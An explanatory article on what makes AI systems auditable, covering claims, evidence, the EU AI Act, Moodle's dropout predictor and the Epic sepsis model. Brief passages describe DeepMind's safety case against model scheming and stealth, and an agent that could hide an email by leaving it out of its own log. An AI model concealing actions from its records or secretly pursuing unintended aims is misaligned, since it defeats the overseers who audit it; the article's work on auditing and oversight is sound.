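# What makes an AI-integrating system auditable: claims, evidence and access for auditors

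## Audits, auditors and the meaning of auditability

An audit is a systematic, independent comparison of claims about something with the evidence for them. The practice comes from accounting, and regulators, researchers and journalists now apply it to software that contains artificial intelligence (AI). An *AI-integrating system* is software in which one or more machine-learned models do part of the work, together with its data, its interface and the people who run it. Examples include a hiring tool that ranks applicants and a learning platform that warns teachers about students who may drop out. *Auditability*, which varies widely between these systems, is the degree to which an independent auditor can determine whether stated claims about a system are true, using evidence they can obtain.

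### Who audits whom

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as an evidence-based evaluation, usually against existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. In *Audits for Trust* (2025), Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck describe an auditor as comparing claims by a system's developers or users with the system's actual behaviour. Under either definition, the auditor needs criteria before starting, because without them the auditor can describe a system but cannot decide whether it passes.

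The organisation under audit is the *auditee*. It is a *provider* if it built the system, or a *deployer* if it only uses it. The provider and deployer of a learning platform are usually different organisations, and each holds evidence the other lacks. The software maker knows why it chose a design, and the university has the students' records.

Auditors differ in how independent they are of the auditee. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024), a blueprint for continuously auditing AI systems, uses an earlier division of auditors into first, second and third parties. A first-party auditor works for the auditee. A second-party auditor has a business tie to it, for example as a hired consultant or a customer checking a supplier. A third-party auditor has no such ties. ProPublica's journalists were third-party auditors in 2016 when they examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts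 used to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour.

Auditors who are more independent of the auditee have less access to its system. An auditee's own staff can read the source code and training data, and can get a fault fixed before release. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because organisations run them in different ways and rarely publish the results. An external auditor who arrives after release has more credibility, but by then the fault may already have harmed people.

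Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence either. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, US$25 million for the audit and US$27 million for other services. Many reformers wanted to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. In *Submission to Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, written with Frank Clarke and Peter Wolnizer for the Australian parliament, Dean (2002) argued that even without those services, the fear of losing the audit fee would have put enough pressure on Andersen to threaten its independence.

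### Models, training and Moodle's dropout predictor

A *model*, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. It contains numbers called parameters or *weights*. *Training* is the computation that sets the weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a body of examples. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the model multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)). The *model configuration* consists of the choices people make before training, such as the inputs, the algorithm and how often training passes over the data. The *trained model* is the result of training that configuration on particular data. Two universities that train the same configuration on their own data get two sets of weights, and may get different predictions for identical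 students, so an auditor who has checked the configuration has not yet checked either trained model. Auditors measure how well a trained model works by running it on *test data*, which are examples not used in its training.

The dropout predictor in Moodle, an open-source platform on which schools and universities run their courses, illustrates the difference. In version 4.3, which Fernsel and colleagues studied, the predictor comes as a configuration without trained weights, and each site trains it on its own data. Its inputs are indicators that Moodle calculates from students' activity on the platform. Two of them come from "Community of Inquiry", a 1999 theory of online learning: *cognitive depth*, roughly how deeply a student engages with an activity, and *social breadth*, how widely the student interacts with others. The predictor suits courses that run entirely online, since a student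 who works offline leaves few traces. Once trained, it flags students likely to drop out and highlights the indicators that influenced each prediction. Teachers can mark a flag as correct, not applicable or wrong. Before going live, a site can run an "evaluation mode", which trains a temporary model on some of the finished courses, tests it on the rest, returns a few performance figures and discards the model.

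### Definitions of auditability

Definitions of auditability differ on what has the property, and some treat it as a property of software. *Auditability* (Liegener, 2012), an entry in a glossary for software services, defines it as a service's capability to be monitored and to reliably and securely generate the events that form an audit trail, from which someone can reconstruct what happened.

Others treat auditability as a property of the organisation. In *Conceptualizing auditability*, Weigand, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) hold that an organisation must disclose information about itself to prove that it complies with rules. They distinguish four levels of auditability, each of which adds to the organisation's knowledge and control of itself. Fernsel and colleagues take three conditions from this work: the system provides information on how relevant values *should* come about, it generates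 information on how they *do* come about, and stakeholders can check the claims against that evidence. In Moodle, such a value might be one student's score for social breadth. If the documentation explains how the score is calculated and a log records the inputs and the result, an auditor can repeat the calculation.

*Auditability as a design problem*, a later paper from Tilburg University, also treats auditability as a property of organisations. It addresses what an external auditor should do when the controls that keep records complete are weak or missing, a difficulty that a definition in terms of software can hide. Without those controls, a log can lack the entry that matters even if every entry in it is accurate.

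Li and Goel (2024), in *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, reviewed the literature on AI audits and auditability together. Verma and colleagues quote a definition of theirs based on disclosure that lets third parties "probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior". The disclosure should also cover the origin and quality control of the training data, how the organisation commissioned, developed and deployed the model, and who governs it. Their conference paper of the same year, *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, adds that organisations must put the necessary measures in place at various stages of a system's life, so auditability is hard to add at the end. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues proposed the related idea of *reviewability* in 2021. It requires rigorous documentation of the technology and the organisation, plus access to logs that show the context of use, so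 that a reviewer can establish whether the system complies with the law.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues instead define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete audit questions. One of their cases is a federal agency that uses machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits. Its system operators wanted to know how the model's average confidence changed over time for each type of fact, while its legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. These questions need different records, so a system that keeps only one kind is auditable for only one of the groups.

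How auditable Moodle's predictor is depends on the definition used. Suppose one auditor works for a university and can read the database of its Moodle site, while another is a researcher elsewhere who has only the public code and documentation. If auditability is a property of the software, the predictor is equally auditable for both. If it is a property of the organisation, it depends on the university's records and is again the same for both. Only the definition by Waltersdorfer and colleagues accounts for the university's auditor being able to settle claims that the researcher cannot.

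Their definition counts as an auditor any stakeholder authorised to examine the system. This is still too loose, because it includes the agency's own operators, and too narrow, because it fits badly with journalists who come uninvited. Wolnizer's older condition, that someone can review the system *independently*, fixes this. An auditor may obtain relevant artefacts and still be unable to answer the question, which is why the definition at the start emphasises settling claims. That emphasis also makes auditability a matter of degree. An auditor may be able to confirm one claim about a system and refute another, while a third remains *undecidable* because the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.

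### Transparency, explainability, traceability and compliance

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system. A provider can publish a great deal without including the evidence that a claim requires, or publish nothing and show that evidence to an auditor in confidence. Under one of the definitions collected in the IT Law Wiki, auditability does not always require a company to open its business models and intellectual property to everyone.

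*Explainability* means that people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. It helps an auditor, but Verma and colleagues hold that an auditor can evaluate a system that is neither transparent nor explainable. For example, an auditor can count a dropout model's errors using only its predictions and a list of the students who dropped out. *Traceability* is the ability to follow an output back to the data and processing steps that produced it. A trace may show which version of the model produced a warning about a student, and on what day, without showing whether the warning was right.

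A system is *compliant* if it meets the rules, and auditable if an auditor can find out whether it does. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a university might give an auditor the code, data and logs of its admissions model, and the auditor might discover that the model rejects qualified applicants from one region twice as often as those from elsewhere. That system is highly auditable but fails its audit. An essay grader, on the other hand, could agree with experienced examiners almost every time, but if its vendor stores no outputs and lets nobody test it, no auditor can establish that the grader is excellent, even though it may be.

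### Claims, evidence and access

The framework by Fernsel and colleagues turns the definition into a procedure for use before an audit. The auditor first derives *verifiable claims* from what the provider and deployer say about the system, and from the laws and norms that apply to it. These concern *validity* (is the output correct?), *utility* (does using the system help?) and *ethics* (does it meet legal and moral standards?). Each claim then determines what evidence the auditor needs. Evidence has a subject, which is the whole system, the model or the data, and a type, which is documentation, raw sources or logs. That makes nine combinations:

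| Subject | Documentation | Raw sources | Logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Functions, limits, design choices, organisational processes | Source code | Records of what the system did and when |
| Model | Algorithm, parameters, reported performance | Weights | Results of training and test runs, individual predictions |
| Data | Structure, origin, quality | Training and test data | Records of how a data set came about |

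The type of evidence determines the technical access the auditor needs: an interface for running tests or retrieving data, a monitoring tool that tracks the system's behaviour, or an explanation of individual outputs. Fernsel and colleagues call these "means of validation".

Few claims need all nine cells. An auditor needs little more than the manual to check that an administrator can switch off Moodle's predictor. Checking that the predictor works equally well for rich and poor students requires predictions, outcomes and information about the students' finances, and therefore access to a site in real use. The framework is useful because it exposes such differences before anyone pays for an audit that cannot reach a result. When it was applied to Moodle, only three of seven claims were judged effectively auditable, although the code is open to everyone.

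*Assessing the Auditability of AI-integrating Systems* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2024), the earlier version of the framework, explains in more detail how each step can go wrong. Vendors state ethical claims so vaguely that auditors have to choose their own measures, and may introduce their own biases. Makers of hiring software and predictive policing tools often keep code, weights and data closed, so auditors have to simulate the system instead of examining it. A model accepts such a wide range of inputs that tests before release may not cover the way people later use it.

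### Power's objection

The accounting scholar Michael Power wrote in 1996 that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", and he doubts that auditability is already there to be discovered. Verma and colleagues summarise this process as negotiating a body of knowledge that institutions will accept and creating environments that are receptive to it. The worry is that procedure starts to matter more than results in the audited organisation. A university that expects an audit writes policies, keeps minutes and fills in forms because an auditor can check those things, and its attention moves from students to paperwork. Similarly, an AI provider could have a complete risk register and immaculate documentation for a dropout predictor whose predictions nobody has ever compared with actual dropouts.

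The best reply comes from accountants who accept much of the charge. Dean, Clarke and Wolnizer wrote after the collapse of Enron and of the Australian insurer HIH, whose accounts for June 2000 included nearly a billion dollars of goodwill, future tax benefits and capitalised expenses. These items followed the accounting standards, but the three professors thought they had very doubtful relevance to whether HIH was solvent. An auditor could check compliance and learn little about solvency, which is almost exactly Power's complaint. But the professors blame the kind of evidence auditors used rather than auditing itself. They argue that, except for cash, receivables and payables, auditors had stopped checking figures against evidence from outside the company and had come to depend on their clients' own calculations. They wanted accounts based on market prices, which come from outside the company.

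This reply works well for some claims about AI. Predictions that students will drop out, for example, can be checked against enrolment records, which are independent of the model. But a teacher who acts on a correct warning may keep the student, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. A claim that a system is fair has no equivalent of a market price until someone chooses a definition of fairness. Outside evidence also doesn't stop people from working towards the measure. A department judged on its dropout rate can make its exams easier. So Power's objection still partly holds, and it points to a gap in the nine-cell grid, which sorts evidence by subject and form but not by who produced it. An auditor should also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false.

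### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union is making parts of auditability a legal duty. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, prohibits some practices, sets transparency rules for others, such as generating synthetic images and text, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its most extensive requirements for permitted systems, including documentation and logging, apply to those classed as *high-risk*.

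A system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which cover areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and education. A provider can argue that a system in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, but must document that assessment and show it to authorities on request. Within education, Verma and colleagues give automated grading and admissions as examples of high-risk uses. A dropout predictor neither grades nor admits students, but Fernsel and colleagues call Moodle's "potentially" high-risk because such systems affect a person's educational success and, through it, their livelihood.

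The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, as the National Law Review notes, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national bodies needed for assessment were late. The Act's sections on the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system on the market or in service by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

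## When a claim about a system can be checked

An auditor who opens a system's code and logs without a claim to test can't tell which of them matter or when to stop looking. The AI Act gives auditors one set of claims, because a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market is in effect claiming that the system meets the Act's requirements.

### Where claims come from

Providers make many claims themselves, in advertising, manuals, contracts and research papers. Workado, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, marketed its detector as 98 per cent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed an order against the company, alleging that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. The order, which the FTC has since made final, bars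 Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

The 98 per cent figure was specific, but nobody could check it without knowing which texts it covered. The same detector could be right about 98 per cent of student essays and 53 per cent of blog posts. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's complaint disputes this, but general-purpose text was still a fair test of what the company had led customers to expect.

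A number can also depend on an undefined word. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, Healthcare Dive reports. (A hallucination is a false or misleading output from an AI model.) The attorney general of Texas argued that the company's figures were inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. Under the settlement, which the law firm Kelley Drye describes in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them. An auditor would need the explanation anyway, because counting severe hallucinations requires a definition of "severe". Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen notes to be 95 per cent confident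 that the true rate is below one in 100,000.

Laws, standards and the deployer's own policies contain further claims, but auditors can rarely test them as written. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, for example, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, but the article doesn't specify which records an auditor would need to test a given claim. A university policy that staff must "use predictions responsibly" needs even more work before an auditor can test it. Fernsel and colleagues advise auditors to search documents, interview the people responsible and decide which claims matter most.

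### Claims, arguments and evidence

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argued that ethics principles alone don't let outsiders hold AI developers to account. They wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Their examples include developers' claims that they follow their own protocols for using data and that they act in line with society's interests. An auditor can compare a data protocol with records of what the developer did, but a claim about society's interests is much harder to falsify because people disagree about what those interests are. Brundage and colleagues call vagueness perhaps the most critical obstacle to verification, and concede that some important claims can't be verified.

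One way to support broad claims comes from safety engineering. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, an engineer may have to give the regulator an *assurance case*, a documented argument for a top-level claim such as "this power plant is safe". Many assurance cases follow the *claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE) method. The engineer divides the top claim into subclaims, gathers evidence for each from tests, design documents or past operation, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. This argument may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. Any unsupported claim counts as an assumption, so a reviewer can see where the case is weakest. In traditional engineering, the top claim is a fixed statement about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the top claim for AI conditional on a given context and stated assumptions.

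Google DeepMind published an assurance case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It also argues that Gemini lacks at least one of these. It supports the first premise with published research and threat modelling, and the second with tests on substitute tasks. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reviewer can concentrate on the premises.

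Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Against the premise about stealth, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had concealed anything. They also couldn't tell what the claim covered, because DeepMind's argument was well structured but didn't define the claim's scope. "The model" might or might not include its tools and memory, and "internal deployment" might mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

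### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what a claim has to fix. An *AI agent* is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending emails. Under their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy, and which version of it applies;
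2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from what the records show.

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these elements. Omitting even one lets people argue afterwards about whether the claim held. If the claim doesn't specify the policy version, the operator can respond to a violation by citing a later, looser policy. If it has no decision rule, either side can wait to see the records before deciding how much a missing approval matters.

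The requirement to name the writers fills the gap that Power's objection exposed in the nine-cell grid. An agent's log may look like that of a mail server that another team runs, but an agent hiding an email can leave it out of its own log and not the server's.

The definition also applies to other systems. Workado could have made its accuracy figure auditable by naming a version of the detector, a kind of text, a set of test texts with known authorship, and a pass mark. An auditor may still be unable to settle an auditable claim, for example if a log it depends on has been lost.

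### Rewriting "a person approves every external email"

Zhao and colleagues apply the definition to an invented firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but "approves" could mean clicking a button in the agent's chat window, or authorising a batch of documents on Monday that the agent sends on Friday. The statement also doesn't specify a policy, period or records.

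Under the firm's policy P-7, approval is a *grant*, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and logs. The grant must identify the recipient and include the attachment's *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. The firm can now make the checkable claim that each attachment the agent emailed outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7.

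| Element | In the rewritten claim |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. A signed-in person must approve a grant for the recipient and attachment before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. |
| Actions and period | The agent's emails with attachments to external addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, which the agent writes; the grant log, which the authorisation server writes; and the delivery log, which comes from the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
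| Decision rule | One email without a valid grant contradicts the claim, provided that the grant log is complete. The claim has support only if the delivery log is complete for March and every relevant email in it matches a valid grant. |

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out:

- emails without attachments;
- the text of the message, since the grant identifies only the recipient and the attachment;
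- separate approval of each email, since one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient;
- other months and other versions of the policy;
- what the person who approved the grant understood or intended, and who is legally responsible.

An auditor should list these omissions beside the verdict, or readers will think the verdict applies to the original sentence. In the invented case, an email with no matching grant contradicts even the narrow claim. Zhao and colleagues wrote the records for teaching and have not tested their method on a running agent.

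### Preconditions from accounting

The definition adapts a routine that accountants follow before they accept a job. In an *assurance engagement*, a practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion to give other people more confidence in some information. The rules for engagements that don't concern past financial accounts are in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that is better known as ISAE 3000.

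Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must establish that everyone involved has a suitable role and that the subject matter is identifiable and can be measured consistently. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people who will use the report must have access to them. The practitioner must also expect to obtain the necessary evidence and to give a written conclusion, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. If a precondition is missing and the parties can't fix it, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

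Zhao and colleagues treat the policy as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. The IAASB says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, which would rule out "safe" and "responsibly".

Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality (how large an error must be to matter), sampling and the auditor's independence. Accountants also tolerate more doubt. ISAE 3000 describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", and allows practitioners to offer either reasonable assurance or a weaker form, limited assurance. But a practitioner may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they can't find enough evidence.

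### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in its scope met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records prove that an action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

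The claim is harder to prove than to disprove because it covers every action in scope. A single email can disprove it by showing that one action did not comply. To prove it, the auditor has to examine every action in scope and also know that the records include them all.

Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, both with valid grants. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the rule must return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a sound rule can never return "supported" if an extra violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records the rule reads. A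 mail gateway that records every email sent removes the difficulty, because its log differs between the two histories.

Showing that a claim is false can also require complete records. If the violation is a missing grant, the auditor must know that the grant log has no gaps, because the grant may have been issued and its record lost. But the log needs to be complete only for the period when someone could have issued the grant. Showing this is usually easier than showing that no email went unnoticed in a whole month.

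These proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them. A badly configured gateway would make the second assumption false. Financial auditors test separately whether the events in the books happened and whether the books contain every event.

An auditor can use a sample to check a claim about a rate. If the firm claimed that at least 99 per cent of the emails had grants, one exception would do little to refute it, but about 300 randomly chosen emails without an exception would support it with 95 per cent confidence. The sample has to come from a complete list of the emails, so missing entries are still a problem.

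An audit may be unable to decide whether a claim is true in any of the cases it examines. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, includes a task in which the agent has to book the nearest available appointment. Using only records from each attempt, the auditors tried to reconstruct which appointments the booking page had offered and which ones other patients had already taken. The evidence was incomplete for all 82 attempts. The evaluator had counted 46 of them as successes, but the auditors could not determine whether the agent had booked the nearest available appointment in any of those 46.

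When an audit cannot decide a claim, that alone does not make the claim likely to be false. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of an AI product called Praxa, uses six grades, including "verified", "preliminary" and "rejected". Its grade "not established" describes the limits of the audit, not whether a capability exists. The audit also distinguishes checking a calculation from checking its inputs. If a provider reports how much text a model processed before and after a change, an auditor can verify the percentage reduction without knowing whether either count is right.

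### Providers that claim too little

If auditability depends on claims, a provider could make its system easy to audit by claiming almost nothing. The Workado order may encourage this, since the company can comply by publishing no accuracy figure. If the only claim about a dropout predictor were that an administrator can switch it off, the predictor would be fully auditable even if its predictions were useless.

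Auditors don't have to accept the provider's list of claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that auditors of the most capable AI systems should verify the company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company therefore can't avoid this evaluation by staying silent. The IAASB similarly tells practitioners to consider what an engagement excludes and why. For example, if a company wants a report on its successful environmental programmes, the practitioner should consider whether it has more significant ones with worse results.

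This reply is weaker where few laws or standards apply, and the AI Act's main high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Calling a system auditable therefore means little without a list of the claims an auditor could settle and the important claims nobody has made.

### Precise claims that miss what matters

Narrowing a claim to make it checkable can exclude the thing people worry about. In the email example, the rewritten claim would still be true if the agent pasted a confidential summary into a message with no attachment. Auditors also narrow their subject in practice, sometimes without saying so. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, criticises an audit that was described as covering systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model, with figures such as sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that the model detects. Those figures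 don't show whether the clinic's software sends the model the right image, or whether a doctor sees the result in time.

Adding a second claim about emails without attachments would be better than returning to the vague claim that "a person approves every external email", because auditors could not reliably judge the pasted summary against that claim either. The CAE method helps to reveal the need for a second claim. Anyone who argues from "every attachment had a grant" to "no confidential information left without approval" has to assume that the messages themselves contained no confidential information, and a reviewer can challenge that assumption.

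Zhao and colleagues accept that their method still can't settle a rule such as "discloses no identifying information", which depends on what the text means. An auditor can have people read a sample of the emails, or can report that the question is unresolved. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the rest.

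### Auditors who write the claims themselves

Fernsel and colleagues warned that vague claims let auditors' biases influence an audit, but they had to word some of Moodle's claims themselves. According to Moodle's documentation, its analytics should change events for the better as well as predict them. From this aim and the predictor's focus on online courses, they formulated the claim that the predictor reduces dropout in such courses. Their reading is reasonable, but another auditor might have chosen better grades or earlier help from teachers as the intended benefit, and might have reached a different verdict.

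The reviewers of DeepMind's assurance case had to make a similar choice, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This threshold undermines one of their arguments. Their second example of severe harm without stealth, after the CrowdStrike outage, is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss is less than half their threshold, so it was not severe harm by their definition, though it would have been with a threshold of $400 million.

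Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves, because otherwise auditors may only be validating methods that the company selected. The IAASB allows criteria designed for a single engagement, provided that they don't mislead the report's users. It also wants criteria to be reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results.

Writing the claim down before looking at the evidence stops auditors from picking whichever threshold produces the verdict they want, and it lets a critic repeat the audit with a different threshold. It can't show that the threshold was a good choice. For that choice, the IAASB prefers that the report's intended users help select the criteria. With a dropout predictor, those users could include students, who may care less about the overall dropout rate than about how often the system wrongly flags them.

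## Claims about validity, utility and ethics

Fernsel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, which need different evidence. An auditor can check a *validity claim*, such as "the students the model flags tend to drop out", by comparing predictions with outcomes. A *utility claim*, such as "fewer students drop out because of the model", also requires an estimate of how many would have dropped out without it. *Ethics claims* range from "the system labels its output as AI-generated" to "the system is fair", and the evidence they need varies as widely.

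### Precision, recall and F1

A dropout predictor can flag a student who later drops out (a true positive, TP) or one who stays (a false positive, FP). It can also fail to flag a student who drops out (a false negative, FN) or correctly not flag one who stays (a true negative, TN). Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is the simplest summary, but it misleads when the event is rare. If 10 per cent of students drop out, a program that never flags anyone is 90 per cent accurate.

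Three other measures leave out the true negatives:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged students who drop out;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of dropouts whom the model flags, which doctors call sensitivity;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Most models produce a score, and people choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold flags more students, which finds more of the dropouts but usually adds false alarms. A provider that reports only recall, or only precision, can therefore improve its figure by moving the threshold. F1 makes this harder, but it can hide other problems, as an invented example with two groups of students shows:

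| | Dropouts | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 160 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Group B | 40 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 80% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Both | 200 | 144 | 56 | 36 | 80% | 72% | 0.76 |

If the provider claims an F1 of at least 0.75, the pooled figure supports the claim. But the model misses 24 of the 40 dropouts in group B. Neither the pooled F1 nor the precision, which is the same in both groups, shows this. An auditor would need each student's prediction, outcome and group, and enough students in the smaller group to rule out chance. Moodle's evaluation mode returns only a weighted F1 and its standard deviation, so it wouldn't reveal the difference either.

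### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a proprietary model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic based its validity claim on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

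In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an *external validation*, a test of the model outside the setting where its developer had built and checked it. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for every correct one.

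AUROCs in other external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The meta-analysis combined the available tests and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model could therefore reach Epic's best figure at some sites, but a hospital had no reason to expect that without testing the model on its own patients.

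Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the gap. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by following the doctor's judgment without giving any new warning. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with a non-clinical definition of sepsis.

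Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients, and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. This time the outside test broadly confirmed the developer's figures, but all four health systems had adjusted the model first, so the result doesn't cover hospitals that use it unadjusted. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, so anyone making a claim about the model's accuracy has to say which version they mean.

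A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, which gave a precision of between 13 and 26 per cent. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but four out of five patients flagged there did not have sepsis. Because sepsis occurred in fewer than 2 per cent of the visits studied there, even a small error rate among the other patients produced many false alarms.

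The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model gives every patient a new score every 15 minutes. At the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when the researchers judged whole visits, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Across the four sites, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

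Even this large study leaves part of the claim open. On Epic's advice, it excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis is also a problem, because a patient counted as a case only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help to make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version arrived, which makes a large distortion unlikely. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic's second version learns from this same definition, so the test could not have shown whether the model also misses the patients whom the definition misses.

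### Utility and what would have happened otherwise

An accurate warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it, if the doctor already knew, or if no effective treatment exists. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and say that this needs further research.

A utility claim is about cause and effect. It compares what happened with the system to what would have happened without it (the *counterfactual*). Nobody can observe both for the same student, so an auditor needs a comparison group that differs as little as possible except in its use of the system. Fernsel and colleagues give as a good example the claim that a system reduces the risk of dropping out of a specific course by x per cent. Even this claim must specify what the system is compared with before an auditor can test it.

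Evidence of validity is a poor substitute for evidence of utility. For Moodle, where no study of the predictor's impact was available, Fernsel and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine feedback on whether its predictions came true. But that feedback measures the predictor's accuracy rather than its impact, and measured accuracy can fall when the system helps students. In the invented example, the model flags 180 students, of whom 144 would drop out without tutoring, so its precision is 80 per cent. If tutoring keeps 36 of those 144 at university, only 108 of the flagged students drop out and the measured precision falls to 60 per cent.

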